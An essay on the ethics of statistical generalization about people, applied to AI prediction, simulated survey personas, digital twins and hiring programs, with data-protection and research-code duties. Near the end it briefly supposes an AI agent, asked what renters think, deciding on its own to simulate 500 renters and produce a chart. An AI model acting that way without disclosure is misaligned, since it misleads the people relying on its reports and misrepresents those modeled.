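In one version, the evidence a belief requires depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a mistaken belief does *k* times as much harm as a correct one does good. Holding the belief is then worthwhile only if its probability exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 9, the threshold is 90 percent, and if *k* is 99, it is 99 percent. A guest who is 95 percent sure that a man is an attendant meets the first threshold but not the second. Mark Schroeder, who defends a version of moral encroachment, argues that mistaking a Black guest for staff is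 especially harmful because it adds to a long history of similar insults.

Sarah Moss argues from the possibility of an exception rather than from the harm a mistake would do. Philosophie.ch (2022) sets out this kind of argument, which applies to Franklin as follows. Any Black man in the club might be an exception to the statistics. The woman has a moral reason to take that possibility seriously, because people have a right to be judged on their own merits. Her statistics cannot rule it out, so she does not know that he is an attendant, however high the percentage. On this view, asking him would help her, but raising the share of Black men in the club who are attendants from 95 to 99 percent would not.

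The argument depends mostly on its second step. In *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, Smartt (2020) argues that Moss's related account of proof in court relies on such a moral rule, and rejects the account. Someone who doubts that morality can decide which possibilities matter for knowledge will not accept the conclusion about Franklin either.

In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner defends evidentialism, the traditional view that only evidence can justify a belief. She argues that moral encroachment would lead people to hold beliefs that fit together badly. Spencer, for example, could believe that his White diners will tip above average but would have to avoid believing that anyone will tip below average. This would be like a teacher expecting half the class to do better than average and having no opinion about the rest.

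Her more serious objection is that justice sometimes requires people to accept unwelcome predictions. American prisons are unjust partly because being Black makes a person more likely to end up in one. Anyone who recognizes this must also accept that a randomly chosen Black American is more likely to be imprisoned than a randomly chosen White one. If high stakes made such predictions harder to justify, they could also make the injustice harder to acknowledge. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* adds that high stakes would make beliefs based on some racial generalizations easier to justify, which is awkward for a theory meant to explain what is wrong with racial profiling.

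### The evidence the woman ignored

Gardiner also denies that the woman followed her evidence. If 95 percent of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one bird dies, you can conclude that it was probably yellow, but not that it was yellow. Likewise, statistics about the staff could at most have justified believing that Franklin was probably an attendant.

Even that belief was probably unjustified, because the woman had other evidence. Franklin was 80 years old, wore a suit and was entertaining friends. Some invented numbers show how much the suit alone could matter. Suppose that 19 of the 20 Black men in the building are attendants, that only one attendant in 100 is out of uniform at any moment, and that members never wear the uniform. The odds that a Black man without a uniform is an attendant are then 19 × 0.01 to 1, or 0.19 to 1, which is a probability of about 16 percent, down from 95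 percent before considering his clothes.

Gardiner thinks people often make this mistake, giving race and gender too much weight and other clues too little. If she is right, respecting the evidence would have spared Franklin the insult, and rationality and morality do not conflict in his case.

But a theory also has to deal with cases in which the statistics favor the mistake. In an altered version of the case, a 30-year-old Black member is standing alone by the coatroom in a dark suit much like the uniform. Gardiner's account would allow the woman to think he is probably an attendant, provided she holds the belief loosely and drops it at the first sign to the contrary. She could still act badly by ordering him about instead of politely asking whether he works there. This seems to explain most of what is wrong in the altered case without assuming that the belief itself needs more evidence.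 It does not satisfy someone who thinks the member has a complaint even if the woman says nothing.

### True, but for what reason?

A person can also believe an accurate statistic but misunderstand it. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguishes a statistical belief's accuracy from its projectability, which is whether the belief can legitimately be extended to unobserved cases. People who believe a statistic make implicit assumptions about the circumstances in which it would hold, and those assumptions can be wrong even when the statistic is accurate.

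Most Black men in the Cosmos Club were attendants, partly because of whom the club had admitted and which jobs were open to Black people in Washington. Someone who understood these reasons would not expect the pattern to hold at a meeting of historians, or at the same club after it had admitted 200 Black members. But someone who vaguely took the pattern as a fact about Black men would expect it in both places. The same mistake can occur with statistics about the heights of trees, so Munton can identify it as a fault in reasoning without relying on any moral premise.

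### The claim to be treated as an individual

Franklin might have complained that the woman did not treat him as an individual. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), Eidelson argues that this complaint is really about recognition respect, not generalizing. Recognition respect means giving a morally important fact about people its proper weight when deciding how to treat them. Here, the fact is that people are autonomous and shape their own lives. In a later article, *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson concludes that treating people as individuals requires taking due account of what their self-defining choices reveal about them.

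Franklin had become a historian, joined the club and invited his friends to dinner there. The woman could not have known all of this, but his clothes and his company were signs of it, and she gave them no weight. Eidelson holds that drawing inferences from race is not disrespectful in itself and that respect can even require it. For example, nobody could properly appreciate Franklin's decision to join the club without considering that he was its first Black member.

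Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish philosopher, doubts that there is a right to be judged without statistics, because all evidence about a person depends on generalizations. A man's suit suggests that he is a guest only because men in suits usually are, just as being Black suggested that a man worked at the club only because Black men there usually did. A right not to be judged by generalizations would therefore forbid every prediction, including the ones that would have helped Franklin. On this view, treating people as individuals can at most mean using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which may include their group.

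Both philosophers would tell the woman to look at the suit. They disagree about cases where a choice and an unchosen fact are equally informative. If a man's birthplace and his work record predicted his reliability equally well, an employer would have no reason, under Lippert-Rasmussen's argument, to prefer one to the other. Under Eidelson's, the employer would have to give the work record due weight, because it reflects what the man has done with his life.

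Another reading of the right concerns who suffers from the mistakes. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, suggests that in law enforcement the right to be treated as an individual entitles people to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. The right doesn't rule out using statistics. To extend the idea to the club, suppose it has 80 White members as well as the 20 Black men, and guests treat every Black man as an attendant and every White man as a member. They will be right about 99 of the 100 men, but the one mistake will always fall on the Black member. He could reasonably object to that rule, even though it is more accurate than most people's judgment.

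### Predictions without beliefs

A program that makes predictions about people may have no beliefs. If only believers can commit doxastic wrongs, a program without beliefs can't commit the wrong that Basu describes, though the people who use it still can. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants are to commit further crimes. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests that COMPAS's predictions might wrong defendants in the way that beliefs do, or in an analogous way, in addition to any unfair sentences that result.

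The analogy is weakest where the wrong depends on a relationship between people. Marušić and White start from the fact that people care a great deal about how others think of them and feel wronged when others disappoint their expectations. Few people have such expectations of a spreadsheet. They may come to have them of a chatbot that remembers their conversations, and feel wronged when it disappoints them, but that feeling could be mistaken.

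Another of Basu's arguments applies more easily to the people who make such programs. According to Gardiner, Basu thinks it is morally wrong to treat people as subjects to be studied and predicted, as Sherlock Holmes does, even when the conclusion is as harmless as what someone ate for breakfast. If that is right, building a machine to predict people could be morally wrong even if its predictions are accurate. But by the same reasoning, much of social science and most polling would also be morally wrong, which is a strong reason to doubt the argument.

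The other positions can apply even if machines have no beliefs, although some need adapting. A defender of moral encroachment could require stronger evidence before anyone accepts a program's output about a person. Gardiner's warning against going beyond the evidence applies when software turns a probability of 70 percent into a plain "yes". Reporting the probability instead would not satisfy Moss, who thinks that even a belief about what is likely can fail to allow for exceptions. Munton's distinction is useful for checking whether a pattern in the training data will hold elsewhere. Eidelson, Lippert-Rasmussen and Jorgensen are concerned with how people are treated, and an employer can mistreat an applicant by following a program's output even if the program has no beliefs.

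Gendler's dilemma changes more, because a person who knows the makeup of the club's staff can't decide not to think of it when a Black man walks past, while an engineer can compute a base rate for one purpose and leave it out of another program. Leaving out an association is harder with a language model, which learned its associations from text. The dialect experiments showed that a model can associate a group's speech with traits that it does not associate with the group's name.

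### An anonymous survey

Suppose a researcher has a model simulate 1,000 private club members and asks them whether attendants should wear uniforms. One persona is an 80-year-old Black historian. The model makes him answer like a typical Black man of his age, and his profession hardly affects the answer.

This persona does not correspond to a real person, so the researcher has not ignored anyone's choices, and Eidelson's complaint does not apply. Lippert-Rasmussen's standard is met if the model has used everything in the description. The usual form of doxastic wronging also requires a particular victim. *If beliefs can wrong, when do they do so?* argues that this is too narrow, and that beliefs about a social group could wrong its members even if the believer has no particular member in mind. On that view, a researcher who concludes from the results that all elderly Black men think alike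 might wrong real ones. The wrong would then come from drawing a false conclusion about the group, which Gardiner would condemn anyway as a mistake about the evidence.

In such a survey, if age and race determine the simulated answers too strongly, the main problem is that the results are less accurate. According to the theory of moral encroachment, how much evidence is needed also depends on what the results are for. A rough simulation may be good enough for choosing the color of the uniforms but not for deciding whether to dismiss the attendants.

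Munton's worry applies fully here because researchers often simulate people to ask about something new. If older Black members opposed uniforms in the past because guests kept mistaking them for staff, they might favor uniforms that clearly distinguish members from staff. A model that had learned only that the group opposes uniforms would predict that they oppose these too.

Digital twins change this case even if the published results are anonymous, because each twin represents one real person who has given hundreds of answers. If a twin's responses are based on that person's age and race instead of her answers, they are presented as hers without taking account of her choices. She then has at least some ground for Eidelson's complaint, though a weaker one than if somebody used the twin to decide whether to hire her.

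### A named applicant

*Differences that make a difference*, a chapter on computational profiling, describes a well-qualified young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children or support a spouse. An employer who expects women to leave may hold the statistics against her. Suppose that 30 percent of the women a company hires leave within three years, compared with 20 percent of the men. Suppose also that this applicant stayed nine years in her last job, and that among recruits with similar records, 11 percent of women and 10 percent of men leave within three years.

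A program that gives her a 30 percent chance of leaving ignores the best available evidence, as the woman at the Cosmos Club did. It is inaccurate, disregards a choice that reveals a lot about the person it is judging, and exposes that person to a serious loss on weak evidence. Each position in this debate therefore gives a different reason against relying on a group label when a model has a better individual record. Lippert-Rasmussen's argument justifies using statistics, but not ignoring more informative ones.

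The philosophers disagree about the remaining difference between 11 and 10 percent. On Lippert-Rasmussen's argument, an employer who counts it does not fail to treat the woman as an individual, although she might have another complaint, such as that it adds to the disadvantages women already face. Eidelson's account also seems to permit counting it, as long as the employer has given her record due weight. Gardiner would accept 11 percent as the right estimate and treat what the employer may do with it as an ethical question. Moss would object that the employer must still take seriously the possibility that this woman is an exception. If Jorgensen's approach is extended from policing to hiring, it matters who bears the mistakes. If the extra point decides close cases, the women who would have stayed lose jobs to men with the same record.

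The company should also ask why women leave. If many leave because it refuses to let parents work flexible hours, the 30 percent figure reflects the company's policy as much as it reflects women, and it could become outdated if the policy changed. A hiring program that treats the figure as a fixed fact about women would make the company less likely to discover this.

Much of the data programs have about applicants is harder to classify than nine years in a job. *Profiling* (Huneman, 2026) examines how people become predictable through digital profiles that they produce unwillingly. The pages an applicant clicked on last winter are individuating information, and they record choices she made. But these are hardly the choices by which she has shaped her life, so a program could use thousands of facts about her and still not meet Eidelson's standard.

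She may also not be able to tell that anything has gone wrong. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* (2025) argues that profiling can deprive people of the resources they need to interpret what happens to them, and that the way organizations use AI often makes injustice difficult to discover. Franklin knew at once what the woman had assumed about him and could correct her, but the applicant receives a rejection and doesn't learn that a program predicted she would leave.

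## What do the makers and users of these models owe the groups they model?

The rejected applicant could complain that a program's assessment of her was wrong, if she knew about it. Wheelchair users would also have a complaint if a city planned a tram line using a model's simulated answers, and those answers understated how much they want level boarding. Although the answers were not about any particular wheelchair user, the city would have acted on opinions it wrongly attributed to them.

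Modelers might have a duty to represent all groups equally accurately, preserve the variation within each group, and let evidence about a person override that person's group label. They might also need to disclose that answers are simulated and avoid using them in place of people's own testimony.

### Equal accuracy

An organization that relies on simulated answers best serves the people its model represents most accurately. If the model makes most of its errors about people with little money or education, as Ratto found, those people are the most likely to get a clinic in the wrong place.

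Some groups are harder to predict than others, though. If no model can predict political independents as well as strong partisans, the only way to make accuracy equal is to predict partisans less well. Suppose a model's estimates are off by 5 points on average for a majority and by 10 for a minority. A developer who can't reduce the minority's error could add random errors to the majority's estimates until they are also off by 10. A parity ratio, the kind of measure Khan and colleagues used, would then improve from one-half to a perfect 1, although nobody would be better off.

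The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the leveling-down objection. If equality is valuable in itself, a disaster that made everyone as badly off as the poorest would be an improvement in one respect, which many people find absurd. The objection defeats a duty to equalize errors, but the wheelchair users' complaint still stands, because they never wanted the city to misunderstand everyone else too. A more sensible duty sets a minimum accuracy for every group, such as requiring the simulation to estimate the group's opinion better than the overall survey average does. It also allows for how consistently people answer the same question twice, so that independents don't count as neglected merely because they change their minds.

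Moving resources from a majority to a minority is different from leveling down, because the minority gains. If a city interviews 1,000 residents and 50 of them use wheelchairs, the margin of error is about 14 points for the wheelchair users and 3 points for the other 950. With 500 interviews in each group, the margin would be about 4 points for each group and for the whole city.

A model that overstates everyone's support by 10 points still gets the differences between groups right, which may be enough for a researcher who only compares groups. But a researcher who knows that a model overstates support by 10 points in one group and not in another can get the same differences by correcting the first estimate, without making the second one wrong.

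### Variation and individual evidence

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that flattening is especially harmful to marginalized groups, because others have long portrayed them as one-dimensional. It also hides people who belong to two groups at once, such as Black women among women. A company that reports only an average doesn't need to capture the variation within a group. But if it presents the answers of 1,000 simulated people as the range of opinion, it has a duty to make that range accurate. An accurate range may be narrow, since the members of some groups do agree.

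Other users only need varied answers, for instance to list ways a new app could cause harm. Wang and colleagues compared personas that had a race, gender, age or disability with personas that had a star sign, a personality type or a few personal details, such as having a cat named George. For every model, the widest range of answers could be reached without demographic labels. Designers who are brainstorming can therefore leave out the labels and avoid the caricatures.

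Makers and users of these models should let evidence about an individual override a label, for the reasons given in the previous section. This duty could reward surveillance, because a shop can know a customer as an individual only by collecting more about her. She may rather be treated like any other 40-year-old than have the shop study two years of her receipts. The duty should therefore cover only information she has agreed to share for that purpose. It matters most for digital twins, which simulate particular people. Suchecki and Florès conclude that their results do not support using simulated respondents as stand-ins for particular people, so for now a seller may have to fulfill the duty by not offering digital twins.

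### Speaking for others

A perfectly accurate simulation would fulfill all of these duties, but some people would still object if a city consulted it instead of residents. Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, describes a case that resembles persona prompting. Anne Cameron, a White Canadian author, wrote partly fictional accounts of Native Canadian women's lives in the first person. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked her to step aside, and she agreed. Nobody had questioned her intentions, but the group found her writing disempowering for Native authors.

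Alcoff worries about speaking for others for two reasons. A speaker's social position affects the meaning and truth of what she says, so she can't assume she has escaped its influence. And privileged people have often reinforced the oppression of the less privileged people they spoke for.

But Alcoff does not conclude that people should speak only for themselves. A well-known theorist came to her university to lecture on the political problems of postmodernism, but said that as a White man he could not speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives and lectured on architecture instead, so the audience missed the discussion it had come for. Rigoberta Menchú, by contrast, spoke for all the indigenous communities of Guatemala, most of which had different languages and customs from her own, and helped make the massacres there known abroad.

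Alcoff prefers that people speak with others rather than for them. Where that is impossible, she wants speakers to examine why they want to speak, how their position affects what they say, whether they will be accountable for it and, above all, what effect it will have. The same words can have different effects depending on who says them. When President George H. W. Bush called Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, a corrupt dictator, he repeated the Panamanian opposition almost word for word. Alcoff argues that the statement, coming from him, also strengthened American imperialism.

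A simulated blind resident might ask for spoken announcements on the trams in exactly the words a real one would use, but only the real resident can return to the next meeting and object if the council has misused her remark. Because a persona can't be held accountable, a person has to take responsibility for what it says.

Alcoff thinks that speaking about people and speaking for them are hard to separate. Even so, the objection that a simulation speaks for people is strongest when the simulation replaces an occasion when they would otherwise have spoken. A forecaster who predicts an election does not speak for the voters, who still vote after the forecast.

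### People whom nobody asks

The British philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced terms for this kind of exclusion in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. A speaker suffers testimonial injustice when prejudice leads listeners to believe her less than they should. This can happen before she speaks, when people assume she has nothing to tell them and so don't ask. Fricker also distinguishes informants, who tell others what they know, from mere sources of information, which others read as a doctor reads a thermometer. Using a digital twin in place of a person treats her as a source of information rather than an informant.

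A researcher who simulates everybody to save money shows no prejudice against anyone. A company that interviews the people it can reach cheaply and simulates the rest treats some groups as informants and others as sources of information, but even this is not testimonial injustice under Fricker's definition unless prejudice explains it. Khan and colleagues use "epistemic injustice" more broadly, for models that systematically misrepresent certain groups as sources of knowledge, whether or not any listener is prejudiced.

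Fricker's other main category is hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the shared concepts to make sense of their own experience. Her best-known example is sexual harassment, a term American women coined in 1975 after comparing experiences that others had dismissed as flirting. A language model trained on text from 1970 might have simulated those women fluently, but its personas would probably also have described the harassment as flirting.

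Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* that a model trained on text from before 2018 would not predict how social media users' concerns about privacy shifted after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018. Retraining the model on newer text helps only after people have changed their minds and written about it.

Replacing people with stand-ins has a precedent in disability research. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson note that researchers have blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind ones, and that such stand-ins do not interact with the world as disabled people do. Someone who has just put on a blindfold lacks the skills that a blind person has built up over years. Relatives and caretakers often spoke for autistic people and advocated medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodations and less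 stigma got little attention. Unlike a blindfolded person, a language model has learned from some text by blind people. But the models in Wang and colleagues' experiment still portrayed people with impaired vision more as outsiders do than as they portray themselves, so comparing the models to blindfolded stand-ins is fair.

Agnew and colleagues object to replacing human participants with models even if the technical faults are fixed. Real participants can withhold data, leave a study, complain, or report an abuse to a regulator or a newspaper. When a model replaces them, these powers disappear or pass to the model's developers.

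They also argue that researchers understand an answer partly by imagining themselves in the participant's place. If an alien pressed the buttons that record a preference for one website over another, the researcher could not be sure that it preferred anything. This argument is weaker when researchers have checked a model against people, because they can use a tested instrument without imagining what it is like to be one. But the loss of power remains even if the model works well.

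Recruiting one or two members of a group is not enough either. *Representation and Epistemic Violence* (Townsend and Lupin, 2021) discusses people whom others treat as spokespeople for a whole group, though they never claimed to be. If a panel had only two blind members and a firm reported the answers of their digital twins as blind people's opinions, the firm would put both members in that position.

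### The case for simulating people anyway

Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals for replacing human participants with models. Fourteen cited speed or scale as a reason, eight cited cost, eight cited demographic diversity, and six cited protecting participants from harm. One proposal estimated that a model costs about a thirtieth as much as workers on a standard online platform. A small charity might otherwise run no survey at all, in which case a simulated one would not replace any human participants.

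A cheap substitute for interviews can change what funders will pay for, and a charity may lose its interview budget. Agnew and colleagues suggest asking the people a model would replace whether they want to give up their role. Some may be glad to, since answering repeated questionnaires can be tedious.

The argument that models can spare people from risky research is harder to dismiss. One proposal mentions experiments on what to say to a suicidal person, which would be unethical to run on people in danger. Agnew and colleagues concede that the models' technical faults don't defeat this argument. That seems too generous, because such an experiment is useful only if someone later says the most effective words to a real person. GPT-4o mini's posts as a person with depression showed no sign of depression, so a message that comforted such a persona might do nothing for a suicidal person. Models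 might still help to rule out obviously harmful wording before clinicians test the rest under supervision.

Using models in pilot studies raises the fewest objections. Even *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) accepts that models can complement participants, though it argues they cannot replace them. If a simulated pilot exposes a confusing question and real people then answer the corrected version, the study loses none of their testimony. The risk is that researchers use the pilot to decide what to leave out of the main study. For example, a team that drops a question because all its simulated farmers agreed won't find out that real farmers are divided.

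Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson are most concerned about replacing people with models when the answer depends on belonging to the group, such as what it is like to be a woman in America today. They are more willing to accept it for labeling tasks, where identity made little difference to the answers.

### Disclosing that answers are simulated

If a newspaper reports that 62 percent of renters support closing a street to cars, readers will assume the figure comes from a survey of renters. If a model produced it, they will trust it more than they should, and renters who disagree will think they are outnumbered.

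Ordinary surveys also contain modeled figures, because pollsters weight some people's answers more than others' and fill in missing ones. This may make it hard to separate survey results from modeled ones, which is a reason to disclose more, including how many people in each group actually answered.

A line at the foot of a chart that reads "responses generated by AI" may achieve little on its own. Alcoff criticizes speakers who begin by announcing their race and class as a kind of disclaimer and then leave the audience to work out what difference it makes. The line on the chart likewise leaves readers to work out what difference the use of AI makes. A useful disclosure would name the model and give its measured error for every group in the chart, or state that nobody has measured it.

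### When a better model needs more personal data

To model its wheelchair users accurately, the city has to collect data about their health, and the fewer there are, the more easily the data will identify someone. Wang, Shan and Ku checked how many of the 1,000 Pew respondents in their profile-swapping study had a unique record. Four demographic facts singled out 0.1 percent of respondents, eight earlier answers singled out 18 percent, and the facts and answers together singled out 90 percent. A unique record does not reveal a name, and an intruder would already need to know some of the person's answers. Still, removing demographic facts from a prompt protects people less than it seems to.

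Researchers can resolve part of the conflict by deciding what they want to estimate. For population estimates from open models, invented profiles worked about as well as real ones, so analysts don't have to give the model real records. Comparisons between groups did need real records, but researchers can leave out any facts they don't use to define those comparisons. Developers can also train a model on group totals instead of individual records, as Suh and colleagues did.

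None of this prevents misuse of an accurate model. A model that can predict which message will persuade wheelchair users to take the tram may also predict which one will persuade them to take out an expensive loan, without identifying anyone. Members of a persecuted religion might reasonably prefer their government to have an inaccurate model of them. Modelers therefore owe a group accuracy only for purposes its members could accept. The developer of a general model can't check every purpose, but a firm that sells access to a detailed model of a minority can turn customers away.

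It is hard to say who should decide what the members could accept, because a group can't sign a consent form. The city could recruit a panel of wheelchair users and allow it to stop the project, which would return some of the power that Agnew and colleagues think replacing people with models takes away. The panel would still be speaking for other wheelchair users, so Alcoff's questions would apply to it too.

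### What the rules require at the end of 2026

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organizations to process only the personal data they need for a given purpose. Article 9 sets stricter rules for special categories of data, which include health, religious beliefs, ethnic origin and political opinions. Organizations may process these only under an exception, such as explicit consent or certain research with legal safeguards. The stricter rules cover party preference, which is often the label models rely on most, because it reveals political opinions.

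Wang, Shan and Ku argue that researchers should judge necessity separately for each estimate. Including religion, for example, can be hard to justify. With the full profile, the median model reproduced 23 percent of the real differences between religious groups, compared with 13 percent with a shorter profile that omitted religion. A firm that included religion would expose a protected fact and still fail to reproduce most of the differences. Wang and colleagues also point out that the respondents consented to a survey without expecting anyone to pass their records to a language model.

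The GDPR gives scientific research more freedom to reuse data, so a seller of digital twins has a stake in what counts as research. In June, EFAMRO and Esomar (2026), which represent the research industry, responded to guidelines on this subject from the European Data Protection Board. They welcomed the clarification and cited the industry's own codes as protection for participants.

These legal limits protect identifiable people. They do not stop a company from misrepresenting Catholics in general with a silicon sample of invented ones.

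The industry's main code is the *International Code on Market, Opinion and Social Research and Data Analytics*, from ICC/Esomar (2025), which more than 60 associations recognize. It allows researchers to give subcontractors only the personal data they need. Anyone who reuses old data must keep to the purpose it was collected for and respect individuals' requests not to reuse theirs. Researchers must also take steps to prevent others from identifying participants, even with AI or from small samples. These rules are directly relevant to firms that build twins from old surveys.

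The Code's narrower rule on synthetic personas requires researchers to tell participants at the start if a synthetic persona, such as an AI interviewer, is collecting data from them. The rule does not cover personas that supply the answers. Disclosing those to readers falls under the broader principle that research must be honest, transparent and truthful.

Esomar also publishes questions for buyers to put to sellers of AI services. One of them, printed with a seller's reply in Toluna's *20 questions to help buyers of AI-based services for market research* (2025), asks for a plain explanation of what the AI does. Esomar's guidance on AI and synthetic data is meant to help buyers understand validation, limitations and ethical use, according to Research World's *World Standards Day 2025* (2025). But a seller can answer the questions and still have a poor model, so buyers need to ask for the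 model's errors for each demographic group.

Among pollsters, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research has warned that replacing respondents is especially risky, but the warning is only advisory. The UK Statistics Authority's *Synthetic Data and Ethics* comes closer to consulting the people modeled, because it asks researchers to consider whether the public would find a project acceptable.

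### Who bears the duties?

Under the ICC/Esomar Code, researchers keep overall responsibility for their research whatever technology they use. Other contributors share this responsibility in proportion to their activities, expertise and control. Clients must make sure their contractors know the Code and comply with it.

The other duties can sensibly be divided the same way. The developer of a general model controls its training, so it should test the model on many groups and publish the results, but it can't know that a city will use the model to plan trams. A survey firm that builds twins holds the personal records, so it is responsible for protecting them, making the twins draw on them, and measuring errors and lost variation in each group whose twins it sells.

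The researcher, and often the client who sets the budget, chooses whether to ask people or simulate them. Disclosure has to pass from the firm to the researcher, then to the client and the public, and it fails if anyone along the way keeps quiet. The client also has the last chance to refuse to act on figures about a group if nobody has checked those figures with its members.

A persona answering a question about trams can hardly have a duty, since it has no say in whether it stands in for anyone. An AI agent told to find out what renters think is a harder case, because it might decide on its own to simulate 500 renters and produce a chart. Its developer should train it to disclose the simulation, but to have a duty in the full sense, the agent would also have to understand why the duty matters and be answerable for neglecting it. It is doubtful that any current system meets that standard.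 Even if one did, the people who deployed it would keep their own duties, as a manager does after delegating a task. Renters who find that the chart misrepresents them need a person who can withdraw it.
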